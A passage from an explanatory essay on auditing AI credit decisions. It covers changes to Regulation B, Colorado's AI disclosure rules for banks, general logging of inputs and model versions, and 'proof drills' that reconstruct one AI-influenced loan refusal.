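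### Questions nobody foresaw

Even a well-chosen audit question may be dropped when the law changes. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which an apparently neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without a legitimate justification. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB concluded that the Act doesn't authorise such claims. The change took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the centre helped to bring a lawsuit against the rule in October on behalf of two organisations. If they win, lenders may again have to ask whether an apparently neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group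 without a legitimate justification.

States can add questions too. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A lender with a monotonic network and perfect reason codes would still violate the rules if it hadn't kept the data behind a denial.

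A fixed list also encourages people to satisfy its wording. Regulation B comes with sample forms that include a checklist of common reasons for refusal. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist when none of its reasons is accurate. It withdrew this circular too in May 2025. The regulation's text still forbids lenders from ticking the nearest reason instead of giving the accurate one, but a refused applicant who receives a plausible reason has little chance of noticing that it is inaccurate.

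Some of this rigidity is avoidable. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a set list of interview questions for everyone with a stake in a system, from its leaders to the people it affects. The researchers tried the list on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The questions revealed problems specific to each system, but the researchers concluded that assessors need flexibility in how they carry out the process. They ran both of these early tests themselves.

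The main alternative to a better list is to keep general records and decide later what to ask of them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* requires Australian government agencies to make AI systems auditable from end to end. It suggests logging inputs and outputs, the system version, and every modification, along with who made it and why. An agency can keep these records without knowing what complaints will arise. Suppose people suspect in 2028 that the lender's model penalises applicants who mention caring for a disabled relative. If the lender has kept the letters and can still run the old model, it can remove the mention from each letter and see which verdicts change, although nobody had thought of the question when it built the system.

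General logging has limits too. Full letters contain sensitive information, and a lender that redacts them to protect privacy may delete the sentence that mattered. Logging also can't add structure that the model lacks.

This suggests that developers need to choose early the few questions that require a special structure, such as those about the influence of particular training data, because adding that structure later means rebuilding the model. For questions that someone can answer by rerunning the system, keeping complete inputs and old versions is more useful than guessing what people will ask.

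### Rehearsing one decision

An organisation can find out whether its records are good enough before a regulator does. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations regularly pick one recent decision that AI influenced and try to reconstruct it against the clock. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses, with the limit depending on the risk. An independent reviewer should be able to follow the resulting file from beginning to end. It needs four things:

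- a timestamped trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- a record of the system in force at the time, including the model version, instructions and key settings
- the main inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- the person responsible, the checks that took place and the reasons for any later changes.

For the lender, this would mean drawing one refusal at random and giving staff three days to produce the file. Bouzoukas would treat a failure as a fault for a named person to fix before a retest, though it wouldn't prove wrongdoing. Checking only one case takes little work but can't reveal a pattern of discrimination. Bouzoukas illustrates the idea with a hypothetical company and reports no trials.

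The drill would better test how staff handle unforeseen questions if an outsider chose the case and then asked one, such as whether the verdict would have changed without one sentence of the letter. It could also teach staff the limits of better records. They can assemble most of the file from good logs, whatever model they use. But the third item is which inputs shaped the outcome, and a log records only which inputs the model received. Staff could calculate each input's effect in a few runs of a monotonic network, but could only estimate it for a language model.
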